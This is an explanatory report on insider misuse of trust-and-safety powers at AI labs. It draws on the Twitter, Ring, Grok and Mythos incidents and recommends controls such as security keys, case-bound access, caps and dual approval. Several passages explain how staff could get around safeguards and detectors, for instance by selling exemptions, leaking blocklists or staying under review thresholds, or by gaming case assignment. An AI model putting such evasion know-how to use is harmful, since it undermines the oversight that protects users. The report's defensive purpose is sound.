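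A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence (Bloomberg's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025)). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed one part of the conviction, for falsifying a document.

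That charge arose from an interview at his home in Seattle. FBI agents asked for proof that the Saudi money was for consulting work, so Abouammo went upstairs, made a false invoice and emailed it to one of them while they waited. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors should have tried him on this charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and not in San Francisco, where the agents worked, and it sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. The justices considered only where the trial should have taken place, and their opinion states as fact that he passed on the data.

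### The worker who deactivated Donald Trump's account

On 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account went offline for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer support worker had deactivated it on their last day in the job.

Many people took this for a political protest or a parting shot at the company. Later that month a former contractor, Bahtiyar Duysak, told the news site TechCrunch that he was responsible but that it had been a mistake. He said he received a user's complaint about Trump's account near the end of his final shift, started the deactivation, closed his computer and left, not expecting it to take effect. He had an obvious reason to play down his intentions, but nobody has shown that he was lying. Lists of revenge by departing staff often include the case, but it is weaker evidence of that motive than its inclusion suggests.

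The tool let a single contractor, with minutes left in the job, take the US president's account offline without anyone else's agreement, whatever his motive. Requiring a colleague's approval for action on such an account would have prevented this whether the worker was angry or careless.

Twitter noticed quickly because millions of people could see that the account was gone. It restored the account and suffered little beyond embarrassment. If the worker had picked an unknown user, that person would probably have received a standard notice and perhaps filed an appeal, and the company might never have learned of the misuse.

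### Ring employees and customers' videos

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbells and cameras that record video in and around people's homes. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting staff watch those recordings without good reason.

According to the FTC's complaint, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could at one time view, download and share any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, looking for cameras whose names suggested they were in bedrooms or bathrooms. This was worse than curiosity, but he seems to have acted without a bribe or a grievance against his employer.

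A female employee at Ring noticed that a male colleague was viewing many accounts and reported him. Her supervisor first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many. The supervisor escalated the report only after realising that the man was watching videos of women he found attractive. Ring then dismissed him.

The supervisor's first answer matters for designing a detector because engineers did have reasons to view many videos, so the number alone did not distinguish spying from work. The employee's choice of accounts did, and so would checking whether a customer complaint or technical fault explained each viewing.

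Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle and to delete data it had derived from videos that staff should not have reviewed. It disputed the FTC's allegations and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier. The FTC also said that Ring did not know how many other employees had watched videos improperly, because it had not monitored who viewed them.

### The market for insider access

Some criminals advertise for corrupt employees on forums and in chat groups, and people who claim to be employees offer their services in the same places. Security companies collect these posts and publish counts.

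Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) found 9,731 posts about insiders in October 2026. The firm had counted 12,653 in July, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*, and 91,321 in the whole of 2025 (Flashpoint, 2026). These totals include many repeated posts, and only 927 of the October posts and 1,132 of the July posts were unique. The October total also includes general discussion of the subject. Flashpoint's analysts singled out just 15 of that month's posts as notable, seven from people seeking insiders and eight from people offering to be one.

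A rival firm, Intel 471, studied a much smaller sample of 85 records. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45 were attempts to recruit, 15 were claims to have inside access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that relied on an insider. Flashpoint found nearly the reverse in July, when about three quarters of the unique posts came from self-described insiders. The firms watch different places and sort posts differently, so neither result is good evidence of whether criminals or employees usually make contact first.

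Intel 471 and Flashpoint also differ on which industries interest criminals most. Transport led in Intel 471's sample, while retail led in Flashpoint's October count among posts that named an industry. Pogorelec notes that Intel 471's percentages do not measure how common insider threats are in each sector. The technology category, which presumably includes AI labs, accounted for 69 of Flashpoint's 927 unique posts.

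These numbers don't show how many employees are corrupt. Flashpoint says it could not verify the claims in the posts, and anyone can claim to work at a bank, take a deposit and disappear. The traders seem to have the same doubt, since some of them, according to Pogorelec, use staged payments or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. Flashpoint also sells a service that monitors these forums, so it benefits when companies find the totals frightening. That does not make its counts wrong, but a company considering the service should ask how many posts named it and how many led to a real employee.

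The advertisements also don't show recruitment that happens in private. If the complaint against TaskUs is right, agents there recruited one another at work, and no forum would have carried a post about it. A lab that finds no mention of itself on criminal forums therefore has only weak evidence that nobody is recruiting its staff.

The posts are better evidence of what criminals want. Intel 471 found requests for staff who could look up restricted information, reset accounts or help with SIM swaps, all routine tasks for support workers. Some buyers offered a payment for each action. Others paid brokers to find employees, or looked for people willing to take a job at the target company to misuse the position. A lab can use such posts to judge which functions of its own tools criminals would pay for, and restoring a banned account is an obvious candidate.

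### Shared features and missing cases

In all the main cases, the workers used access that their employer had given them, and most could reach far more than their work required. Alzabarah did not need users' personal data to keep the site running, and Ring's contractors did not need every customer's videos. TaskUs agents needed to see customer records, but only those of the customers they were helping.

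People, rather than software, uncovered most of these cases. A colleague reported the Ring employee, intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah, and Trump's followers could see that his account was gone. The main exception is Coinbase, which says its monitoring caught agents viewing records without a reason, though the monitoring did not show how far the scheme had spread.

This pattern could be misleading, because a company that catches an employee through its logs after one improper search usually dismisses them quietly. Cases reach the public when they involve large losses, famous victims, a regulator or a leak to the press. The known cases therefore probably make automatic detection look less effective than it is, and they are poor evidence of how often misuse happens or how long it typically lasts.

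The known cases also leave out staff who were never caught. Theft tends to come to light because victims notice that their money is gone, but people usually never find out that a stranger has looked at their private videos or messages, so they don't report it. Misuse out of curiosity is therefore likely to be much more common than its share of the known cases suggests.

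## Listing what an AI lab's safety staff could misuse

The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that every Ring employee could at one time watch any customer's videos. To avoid a similar mistake, an AI lab can start by listing what its staff can do to users, customers and the models.

The list works best if each entry is an effect, such as "suspend an account", rather than a job title or a program. The lab can then identify everyone who can cause that effect by any route. This often includes people outside the safety team, such as an engineer who can edit the account database directly. Written policies are a poor guide because they record who should have a power, which may differ from who has it. It is better to check the permissions in each system, then sit beside a reviewer for a shift and write down every action the reviewer's tools allow.

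For each effect, the lab also needs to work out what someone could do by misusing it, who would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Seven powers would probably appear on any large lab's list. Labs have publicly described some of them. Others are inferred from what the work seems to require, which doesn't imply that labs deny or hide them.

| Power | Possible misuse | Who would notice | Can the lab undo it? | Basis |
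|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged conversations | Blackmail, spying, prying | Probably nobody outside the lab | No | Anthropic and OpenAI describe it |
| Suspending and restoring accounts | Cutting off a critic, or letting a swindler back in | The user after a suspension, perhaps nobody after a restoration | Mostly | OpenAI describes bans and appeals |
| Exempting customers from safeguards | Selling answers that the model would normally refuse to give | Perhaps nobody | Only for the future | Inferred |
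| Changing system prompts or filters | Slanting answers for every user | Users, if the change is clumsy | Yes, except for answers already given | xAI has described prompt changes; filters inferred |
| Seeing detection rules | Telling criminals how to stay unnoticed | Perhaps nobody | Partly, by changing the rules | Inferred |
| Granting entry to restricted models | Giving outsiders a dangerous model | The lab or its partner, if either checks who is using the model | Only for the future | Inferred from limited releases |
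| Referring users to the police | Sending officers to an innocent person's home | The user and the police | No | OpenAI describes it |

### Reading flagged conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on reading consumers' chats. Anthropic bars employees from reading them by default, with exceptions for chats shared as feedback and for policy reviews by designated Trust & Safety staff. It does not specify which employees may read chats shared as feedback, so someone who reports a bad answer about their divorce may be showing the conversation to a wider group than the designated staff. The rule covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code through those plans. Anthropic has a separate page for business customers.

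OpenAI says that trained personnel assess flagged activity inside secure systems, with limited access to user information and under confidentiality and data protection requirements. It does not say which employees it denies access. "Personnel" could include contractors, and OpenAI has advertised for a manager to divide review work between outsourcing firms and its own employees. Anthropic was explaining data protection and OpenAI was explaining how it responds to threats of violence, so the difference in wording is not good evidence that Anthropic's practice is stricter.

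Neither company says how many people can read chats. "Designated members" could mean 12 people or 1,200, so anyone judging these rules should ask for the number. It is also worth asking who can change the default, and whether that person can do it alone.

A reviewer could do more harm with flagged conversations than with a random sample of chats. Detectors flag signs of violence, crime or distress, so the review queue collects many of the chats that users would least want a stranger to see. A reviewer could use one to blackmail its author, or pass an exile's messages to a government, much as Ahmad Abouammo did with information about Twitter users. Users can't tell when someone has read their conversations. The lab will know only if it logs what reviewers open and somebody checks the log, and even then it can't take back what a reviewer has learned.

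Reviewers cannot open the chats of business customers who keep the data themselves, because the lab does not hold those chats.

### Suspending and restoring accounts

When OpenAI bans someone, it may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. A spiteful reviewer might therefore be able to do more than lock one account. If a reviewer can decide alone that two accounts belong to the same person, they could link a stranger's account to a known criminal's and get both banned.

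A wrongly suspended user notices at once and can appeal. The lab can then restore the account in seconds, but a user locked out on the day of a deadline has still lost that time. OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. This protects users against a malicious reviewer as long as someone else handles the appeal.

Restoring an account for a bribe is much harder to spot. The swindler who paid for it has no reason to complain, and the people the swindler later cheats don't know that the lab once banned the account. The lab can ban the swindler again, but it can't reverse the frauds committed in the meantime. Suspending and restoring accounts should have separate entries on the list, even if staff do both from the same screen.

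### Exempting customers and seeing detection rules

Some customers have good reasons to ask for things that a model's safeguards block. A firm that tests banks' defences may need working attack code, and a virologist may need details that the lab would not give to the public. If the lab agrees, an employee has to loosen the safeguards for that customer. A corrupt employee could sell the same exemption to a criminal, or quietly extend a legitimate customer's exemption to a second account.

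An exemption can also remove the evidence of its own misuse if it switches off the detector as well as the block, because the customer's requests then stop producing flags for reviewers to check. A lab could instead keep the detector running and record what it flags, while still letting the requests through. The lab can cancel a bad exemption quickly, but it can't take back what the model has already written.

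The same sort of buyer would value knowledge of the detectors. OpenAI publicly names several of its methods, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Publishing these names does little harm, but the details would be far more useful to someone trying to evade detection. If a blocklist leaked, people could avoid the words on it, and if they learned that ten refused requests in an hour triggered a review, they could stop at nine.

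Analysts probably need some of these details, since part of their job is to tell engineers where the detectors go wrong. A leak would show up, if at all, as fewer flags, which could also mean that users were behaving better. The lab could replace a blocklist within a day, and retraining a classifier would take longer, but it has no reason to do either until it suspects a leak.

### Changing system prompts: the Grok incidents

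A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. Many users usually get the same prompt, so one edit can change millions of answers. A change to a filter, which blocks certain requests or answers, can affect as many.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, twice reported unapproved changes to its prompt in 2025. In February, users who looked at Grok's instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

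On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

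Both explanations come from xAI itself, which did not identify the person responsible in either case as a member of a safety team. If Babuschkin's account is right, the February employee was careless rather than malicious. The May change is harder to classify because xAI gave no motive.

By May, xAI had a review process, but one person still changed the live prompt. A lab's list should therefore record who is technically able to change the live prompt without review, which may be more people than the rules allow.

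Users noticed these changes because they were clumsy. An instruction to describe one company's products slightly more favorably would be much harder to detect, and nobody knows how many such changes have gone unnoticed. The known cases may make prompt changes look easier to monitor than they are. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use. Restoring an old prompt takes minutes but does not correct the answers people have already read.

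### Entry to restricted models: Claude Mythos Preview

Labs sometimes give a new model to selected partners without releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it thought criminals could misuse the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners used it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies in the state, explains that the programme restricted the model to secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

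Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cited documents and an unnamed person who said that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the person also said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, and mentioned screenshots and a live demonstration as support for the account. A demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't show what they did with the model at other times.

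The group succeeded partly because one member was a third-party contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. They also needed the model's web address, which, according to TNW, they guessed from their knowledge of how Anthropic names the addresses of its other models. An unpublished address gives little protection against someone who has a working login and can guess it. TNW attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor that held access credentials.

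Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April and reported no other access control concerns. The Center put the number of outsiders at three, based on press reports. Anthropic does not seem to have published a final account of its investigation, so it is unclear whether the contractor knowingly misused their access, and what happened to them.

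The incident is relevant to the power to grant access to restricted models, although none of these accounts involves a member of Anthropic's safety staff using that power. If the reports are right, the contractor's access let the group in without anyone approving them as users. A list of only the employees who approve partners would have missed this route, so the list also needs to include each vendor with working credentials and that vendor's contractors.

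It is not clear who first noticed the group's access. The California bulletin dates the release to 14 April and other accounts to 7 April, so the group had the model for one or two weeks before Bloomberg's story of 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, but it may already have known. Revoking the access stopped the group from using the model, but they would still have known about any serious web browser flaw they had already found with it.

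### Referring users to the police

OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Staff first pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk more thoroughly against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria for referral are flexible, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat.

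This flexibility is sensible, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest reviewer to hide abuse. A reviewer with a grudge could report a user's violent short story to the police as a real plan and, if challenged, call it an honest mistake. Even if the police came to the user's home, the user might never learn which employee made the referral or why. The lab could later tell the police that it was wrong, but it could not undo an arrest or the disclosure of the user's private messages.

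A reviewer could also misuse the power by deliberately failing to act. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss flagged cases, and if one dismissed a real threat to protect a friend, nobody would have reason to complain unless the violence took place. Other powers on the list could be misused in the same way, since a corrupt employee may be paid to leave an account open as well as to restore one.

OpenAI may also alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The parent may receive an email, text message or phone notification, which OpenAI says includes only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In April 2026, OpenAI was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive alerts. These alerts belong on the list with police referrals because a malicious reviewer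 might use a false alert to expose something a teenager had kept from their parents.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The case of the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 is relevant because of how he allegedly prepared, although it involved no safety tool.

On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that the company said it used its AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. He worked on the product team, and OpenAI has dismissed him.

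The rest of the case against him consists of allegations. Prosecutors say he installed the device on about 28 September, and that cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates although he had no authority to attend meetings there. According to a court filing described in The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026), he had asked an internal "productivity agent", an AI program for employees, which meeting rooms executives used and where they met external partners.

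In November, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported a further allegation that the employee had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, which covered only model weights, source code and customer data, because the files may have been of other kinds.

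The defendant is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors also described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project, though it is unclear whether vetting would have uncovered them. The messages may explain a motive, but the charge does not require proof that he acted for a foreign government.

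He entered no plea at his first appearance. The reported court rulings concern only whether he should be in custody before trial, not whether he is guilty. A judge ordered him detained on 19 October, and he was later freed on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and the judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

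If the allegation about the agent is true, his conduct is closest to the reading power on the list, although he was looking up executives' meetings, not users' chats. Asking where people usually meet looks like normal office work, so an alarm based on that question alone would mostly flag employees with ordinary reasons to ask, such as booking a room.

An AI assistant connected to the lab's review system could also make it easier for safety staff to pry into users' conversations. A reviewer could ask it for every user who had mentioned a particular person, with no flagged message to justify the search. The list should therefore include what each AI agent can look up or change for the employee using it.

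### Ranking the powers

None of these incidents involved a safety reviewer at an AI lab abusing a review tool. The closest parallels are the cases at Twitter and Ring, where staff misused similar access to users' data. Four incidents, counting the two changes to Grok separately, are far too few to show that lab reviewers behave better, especially since a lab could quietly dismiss a reviewer for prying.

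Without a record of how often people misuse each power, a lab has to rank the powers by judgement. One simple method is to score each kind of misuse from 1 to 5 for harm, reversibility and visibility, where a higher score is always worse. A 5 for reversibility means nobody can undo the damage, and a 5 for visibility means nobody outside the lab is likely to notice. The scores below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

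| Misuse | Harm | Reversibility | Visibility | Total | Rank | Total without visibility | Rank without visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a user's chats to sell them | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Exempting a criminal from safeguards | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Referring an innocent user to the police | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Changing the system prompt to slant answers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
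| Suspending an innocent user | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Reading gets only 3 for harm because it usually hurts one person at a time, though for a dissident the harm could be much worse. The exemption gets 3 for reversibility because the lab can cancel it but cannot take back the answers the model has already given. The prompt change gets 1 for visibility, assuming it is as obvious as the changes to Grok were.

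Visibility is worth keeping in the score. Without it, police referrals move from third place to first, and reading chats comes second. A lab that spent its security budget in that order would concentrate on misuse of referrals, which the user, their family and perhaps a lawyer would question anyway. It would give lower priority to staff reading chats, even though the lab's own checks may be the only chance of catching that.

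Multiplying the numbers instead of adding them gives the same ranking, with 75 for reading, 60 for exemptions, 40 for police referrals, 8 for prompt changes and 4 for suspensions. Without visibility, police referrals again come first with 20, followed by reading with 15, exemptions with 12, prompt changes with 8 and suspensions with 2.

The ranking is more sensitive to the scores themselves. If the lab raised the harm score for a false police referral from 4 to 5, the referral's total would equal an exemption's. The top three are too close for their order to matter much, and a sensible lab would protect all three before worrying about suspensions.

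Small differences in how the lab describes a misuse can matter more. Restoring a swindler's account for a bribe might score 3 for harm, 2 for reversibility and 5 for visibility. The total of 10 is twice that for suspending an innocent user. A subtle prompt change would also reach 10 if it scored 4 for visibility instead of 1. A single entry for "account actions" or "prompt changes" would hide these differences.

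The scores also leave out how likely each misuse is, which depends partly on how many people hold the power. If 300 reviewers can read chats and two managers can grant exemptions, a criminal looking for someone to bribe or deceive has 150 times as many targets for the chats as for the exemptions. The lab should write how many people hold each power beside its score. Unlike the other numbers, this count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and the lab can reduce it.

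## Limiting access and checking who is using it

A lab that has cut the number of people who can read users' chats from 300 to 60 still has to check that whoever logs in is one of the 60 and has a reason to open a particular chat. It also has to limit the damage from someone who passes both checks and misuses the access.

The usual reference for such controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue written for US federal agencies that many companies also use. Many of its controls leave details for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires an organisation to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk within a period that the organisation chooses. A lab could choose an hour or a month and truthfully say that it follows the standard, so anyone assessing the lab needs to know which period it chose.

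### How a security key defeats a false login page

The hackers who attacked Twitter in 2020 used a false login page to get past both the password and the second proof of identity. A hardware security key defeats this trick because the employee has no code to type or read out. The key works as follows:

1. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates two linked numbers for that site's web address. The private number stays inside the key, and the site stores the public one.
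2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the key the challenge and the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The employee touches the key, which uses the private number for that address to sign the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature against the public number and lets the employee in.

A fake page has a different address from the real site, so the security key has no private key for it. Copying the challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still passes on the fake page's address.

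NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues) sets out the current US federal rules for logging in. A login method counts as phishing-resistant only if it does not rely on the user's vigilance. Codes that people type in do not qualify, because they are not tied to a particular session, so an impostor can pass them on.

Passkeys that sync between a person's phone and laptop also check the address, but syncing copies the private number. NIST's highest assurance level requires keys that nobody can copy. A reviewer whose passkey is stored in a personal cloud account may be only as safe as that account, so a lab should give people with privileged access a physical key.

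Security keys stopped an attack on Cloudflare, an internet security company (Cloudflare, 2022). On 20 July 2022, at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried those passwords on the real page but could not log in without a key.

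Cloudflare sells security products, and its account of the attack promotes several of them. But the attacker had working passwords and still failed to log in, which is good evidence that the keys stopped the attack. A very similar attack on the communications company Twilio succeeded at around the same time, though the two companies may have differed in more than how their staff logged in.

The false page would then have downloaded software for controlling the victim's computer remotely, but none of Cloudflare's employees got that far. A key gives little protection once an attacker controls a computer where the employee is already logged in. A lab can reduce this risk by letting the review tool open only on lab-managed computers and by asking for the key again before a sensitive action.

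Keys also do little good if staff can still log in with an older method. Twitter turned off the older methods when it switched to keys. About 90% of its 5,500 employee accounts had enrolled a key by the deadline, and the rest followed within a month as people came back from leave, according to TechTarget's *Twitter details internal Yubico security key rollout*. A lab should expect some latecomers too. Locking them out of the review tool for a few weeks is safer than keeping codes working for everyone.

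### When an employee loses the key

Eventually an employee will lose a key and ask the help desk for another way in, and a criminal can make the same request. In July 2025, the FBI and CISA updated a joint warning to describe attackers who posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move the second proof of identity to a device the attackers controlled. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes callers who used such resets to get into payroll systems and redirect employees' wages.

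The callers can be convincing. NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* lists tricks such as threatening the agent with an angry boss and playing the sound of a crying baby. Callers also tend to know a lot about the person they are impersonating. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises help desks to reject requests supported only by an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the extortion group ShinyHunters already has such details from earlier thefts.

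Mandiant's procedure for periods of heightened risk is much stricter. The agent holds a live video call in which the employee shows a government identity card next to their face, and checks the name against company records. The agent also gets approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel, and calls the employee back on a number already on file. The callback defeats a caller who has faked the number on the agent's screen. The manager may also catch an impostor, for example by seeing the real employee at a nearby desk.

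Video is becoming less reliable as proof of identity. An analysis of 17 face-swapping tools in the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) found that many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person convincingly in real time. McWalters (2026) warns in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* that attackers also clone executives' voices from public recordings and use them in calls to help desks.

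For the 60 people who can read chats, a lab can be stricter than Mandiant and require an in-person visit. NIST recommends encouraging people to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so each reviewer should have a spare key. If each reviewer loses both keys once every five years, the lab will handle about 12 visits a year. A contractor abroad could collect a new key at their own office from someone outside their team. They might have to stop reviewing for a day or two, which is acceptable for a rare event.

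The help desk should have less power. Diallo, who works on threat intelligence at the login company Okta, recommends that front-line agents have no permission to reset passwords or register new devices. They could instead issue temporary codes, which the system would block for administrators and other valuable targets. A caller who fooled a front-line agent still could not get into the review tool.

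Agents also need to be allowed to take their time when checking identity. Many help desks measure agents' average call time, and McWalters argues that this pushes agents to skip checks. He recommends dropping the measure for calls that require proof of identity. NCSC New Zealand adds that the procedure should cover what to do when a caller can't prove who they are. Without such a rule, an agent facing a desperate caller has to improvise.

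The same problem arises when the lab's support staff restore a user's account. NIST requires online services to notify the account holder after every recovery, with instructions for disputing it, and to support at least two addresses for such notices. If a bribed support agent moved an account to a scammer's email address, a notice to the old addresses would give the owner a chance to object.

### Roles, open cases and temporary access

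After someone logs in, the tool has to limit what they can open. The simplest method is role-based access control, in which the lab assigns permissions to each role and staff receive the permissions for their role. It is easy to manage, but NIST warns that it can increase risk if a role provides more information than the work requires. A "safety reviewer" role with access to any user's chats would provide too much.

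Attribute-based access control is a finer method that also bases access on factors such as the time of day, the action and the kind of record. A lab can use it to show a reviewer a conversation only while the account is the subject of an open case that the system has assigned to that reviewer. Under such a rule, the Ring employee who watched recordings from at least 81 women would have needed an open case for each of the women's accounts.

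A dishonest reviewer could try to create a case by having a friend report the target's account. Random assignment makes this unreliable, since a single report has a one in 60 chance of reaching that reviewer if there are 60 reviewers. But if the friend files 40 reports and the system assigns each separately, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer rises to about 49%. The system should therefore merge reports about the same account into a single case.

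Investigators who trace fraud rings need more freedom to look up accounts because they can't know in advance which ones are connected. A lab could let them add linked accounts to a case if they write a reason for each, and require a colleague's agreement after the first five or so. If a lab has an investigation page that works without a task from the queue, as Coop's does, it should open that page only to these investigators.

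Some powers, such as searching every user's chats or changing colleagues' permissions, aren't tied to a single case. Just-in-time access suits these powers because nobody holds them permanently. An employee who needs one requests it with a reason and, if approved, has it for a limited time, perhaps two hours, before it is removed automatically. Mandiant recommends that companies abolish permanent access for their most powerful administrators and require approval and a justification each time they need access. Diallo would require two people to authorise each request.

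Suppose an administrator needs privileged access for two hours a week. If the access is permanent, someone who steals the administrator's login can use it during all 168 hours of the week. Just-in-time access, which is granted on request and then expires, reduces that to two hours, or about 1% of the week. The thief can still request access at other times, so the benefit depends on whether the approver checks that the request is genuine.

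Access also has to be withdrawn reliably. NIST prefers automatic removal after a set time to removal at an administrator's convenience. It also points out that in some systems, removal takes effect only when the person next tries to open the file. A reviewer could keep a conversation open on the screen all weekend, even after their permission ends, so the tool should close open records at that point.

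Staff with privileged access should use a separate account for ordinary work. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, which applies NIST's catalogue of security controls to cloud services for the US government, requires people with access to security functions to use accounts without that access for everything else. A reviewer who opens a harmful email attachment in the ordinary account then exposes less than they would in the privileged one.

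### Masked fields, blocked exports and daily caps

Once a reviewer opens a conversation, the tool can still mask the user's name, email address and phone number, which the reviewer rarely needs to decide whether a message breaks the rules. It can reveal each field only when the reviewer clicks on it and gives a reason. Masking makes it harder to find a particular person or sell their details, but it protects chatbot users less than bank customers, because chatbot users often mention their name, employer or street in the conversation itself.

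The lab can also block downloading, printing and copying from the tool. That stops an employee from taking a million records on a memory stick, but not from photographing the screen, as Coinbase's bribed support agents allegedly did. The lab therefore also needs to limit how many records each person can open.

A simple sum shows how much a limit helps:

records one insider can copy = records opened per day × days until detection

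Suppose a reviewer can open 400 records a day and the lab takes 140 days to notice the copying. The reviewer could copy 56,000 records. Capping access at 50 records a day would reduce the total to 7,000, while noticing within seven days would reduce it to 2,800. Both changes together would reduce it to 350. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect of each change.

| Records per day | Days until detection | Records copied |
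|---|---|---|
| 400 | 140 | 56,000 |
| 50 | 140 | 7,000 |
| 400 | 7 | 2,800 |
| 50 | 7 | 350 |

The cap alone cuts the loss to an eighth, faster detection alone cuts it to a twentieth, and the two together cut it to a 160th.

The daily cap on records and the time it takes to detect misuse affect each other. A reviewer who opens 400 records a day may stand out, while one who stays just under the cap looks like everyone else and could take longer to catch. A lab that introduces a cap should not assume that its old detection time still holds. It should also count every record the reviewer opens, including those for real cases, because a bribed reviewer can photograph those too.

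The right cap depends on reviewers' normal workload. If they usually handle 40 cases a day, a cap of 50 leaves room for a busy shift, but a cap of 400 protects almost nobody. During a surge of reports, a manager could raise the cap for a day, provided that the reviewer can't raise it and the old value returns automatically. The lab should apply the cap to the total across all its tools. Otherwise a reviewer could open 50 records in the review tool and another 50 in the appeals tool.

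Caps do little against a spy who wants one person's chats. Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee, passed on information about just two dissidents, and no practical cap would have stopped him. Tying access to an open case helps more against this kind of spying, because it would have required him to have a reason to look at those two accounts.

### Two-person approval

A lab can require a second person to approve the actions that could do the most harm. NIST calls this dual authorisation and recommends it to reduce insider risk. At an AI lab it would suit exemptions from safeguards, changes to the system prompt, referrals to the police, the reinstatement of banned accounts and any action on many accounts at once.

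Requiring approval would not suit every decision. If 60 reviewers each sent 20 decisions a day for approval and each decision took three minutes to check, the checking would take 60 hours a day. The lab would need about eight people to do it full-time, and they would probably soon start approving decisions without reading them.

Suppose that 1% of staff would attempt a serious misuse in a given year, and that approvers allow 20% of bad requests. Then 0.2% of staff (1% × 20%) would succeed. In a team of 300, that means three attempts a year and one success about every 20 months, compared with three successes a year without approvers. The true rates are unknown, but the calculation helps show what could go wrong.

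| Situation | Bad requests that succeed | Staff who succeed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No second approval | 100% | 1% |
| Approver checks each request | 20% | 0.2% |
| Approver agrees out of habit | 90% | 0.9% |
| Requester chooses an accomplice as approver | 100% | 1% |

Habit is probably the more common reason approval checks fail. If 499 of the last 500 requests were fine, an approver naturally tends to approve the next one, particularly when a trusted colleague sent it. An approver who sees only "Restore account 48213?" can do little more than guess. Approvers need to see the evidence behind each request and have enough time to read it.

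Collusion does less damage if the system, rather than the requester, chooses the approver. Suppose 1% of approvers would help a wrongdoer and the rest approve 20% of bad requests. If the system picks approvers at random, 20.8% of bad requests pass, compared with 20% if no approver colluded. If requesters choose, a wrongdoer with one accomplice can get every bad request approved. NIST suggests rotating the approval duty to reduce collusion, which also makes it harder for two people to settle into an arrangement.

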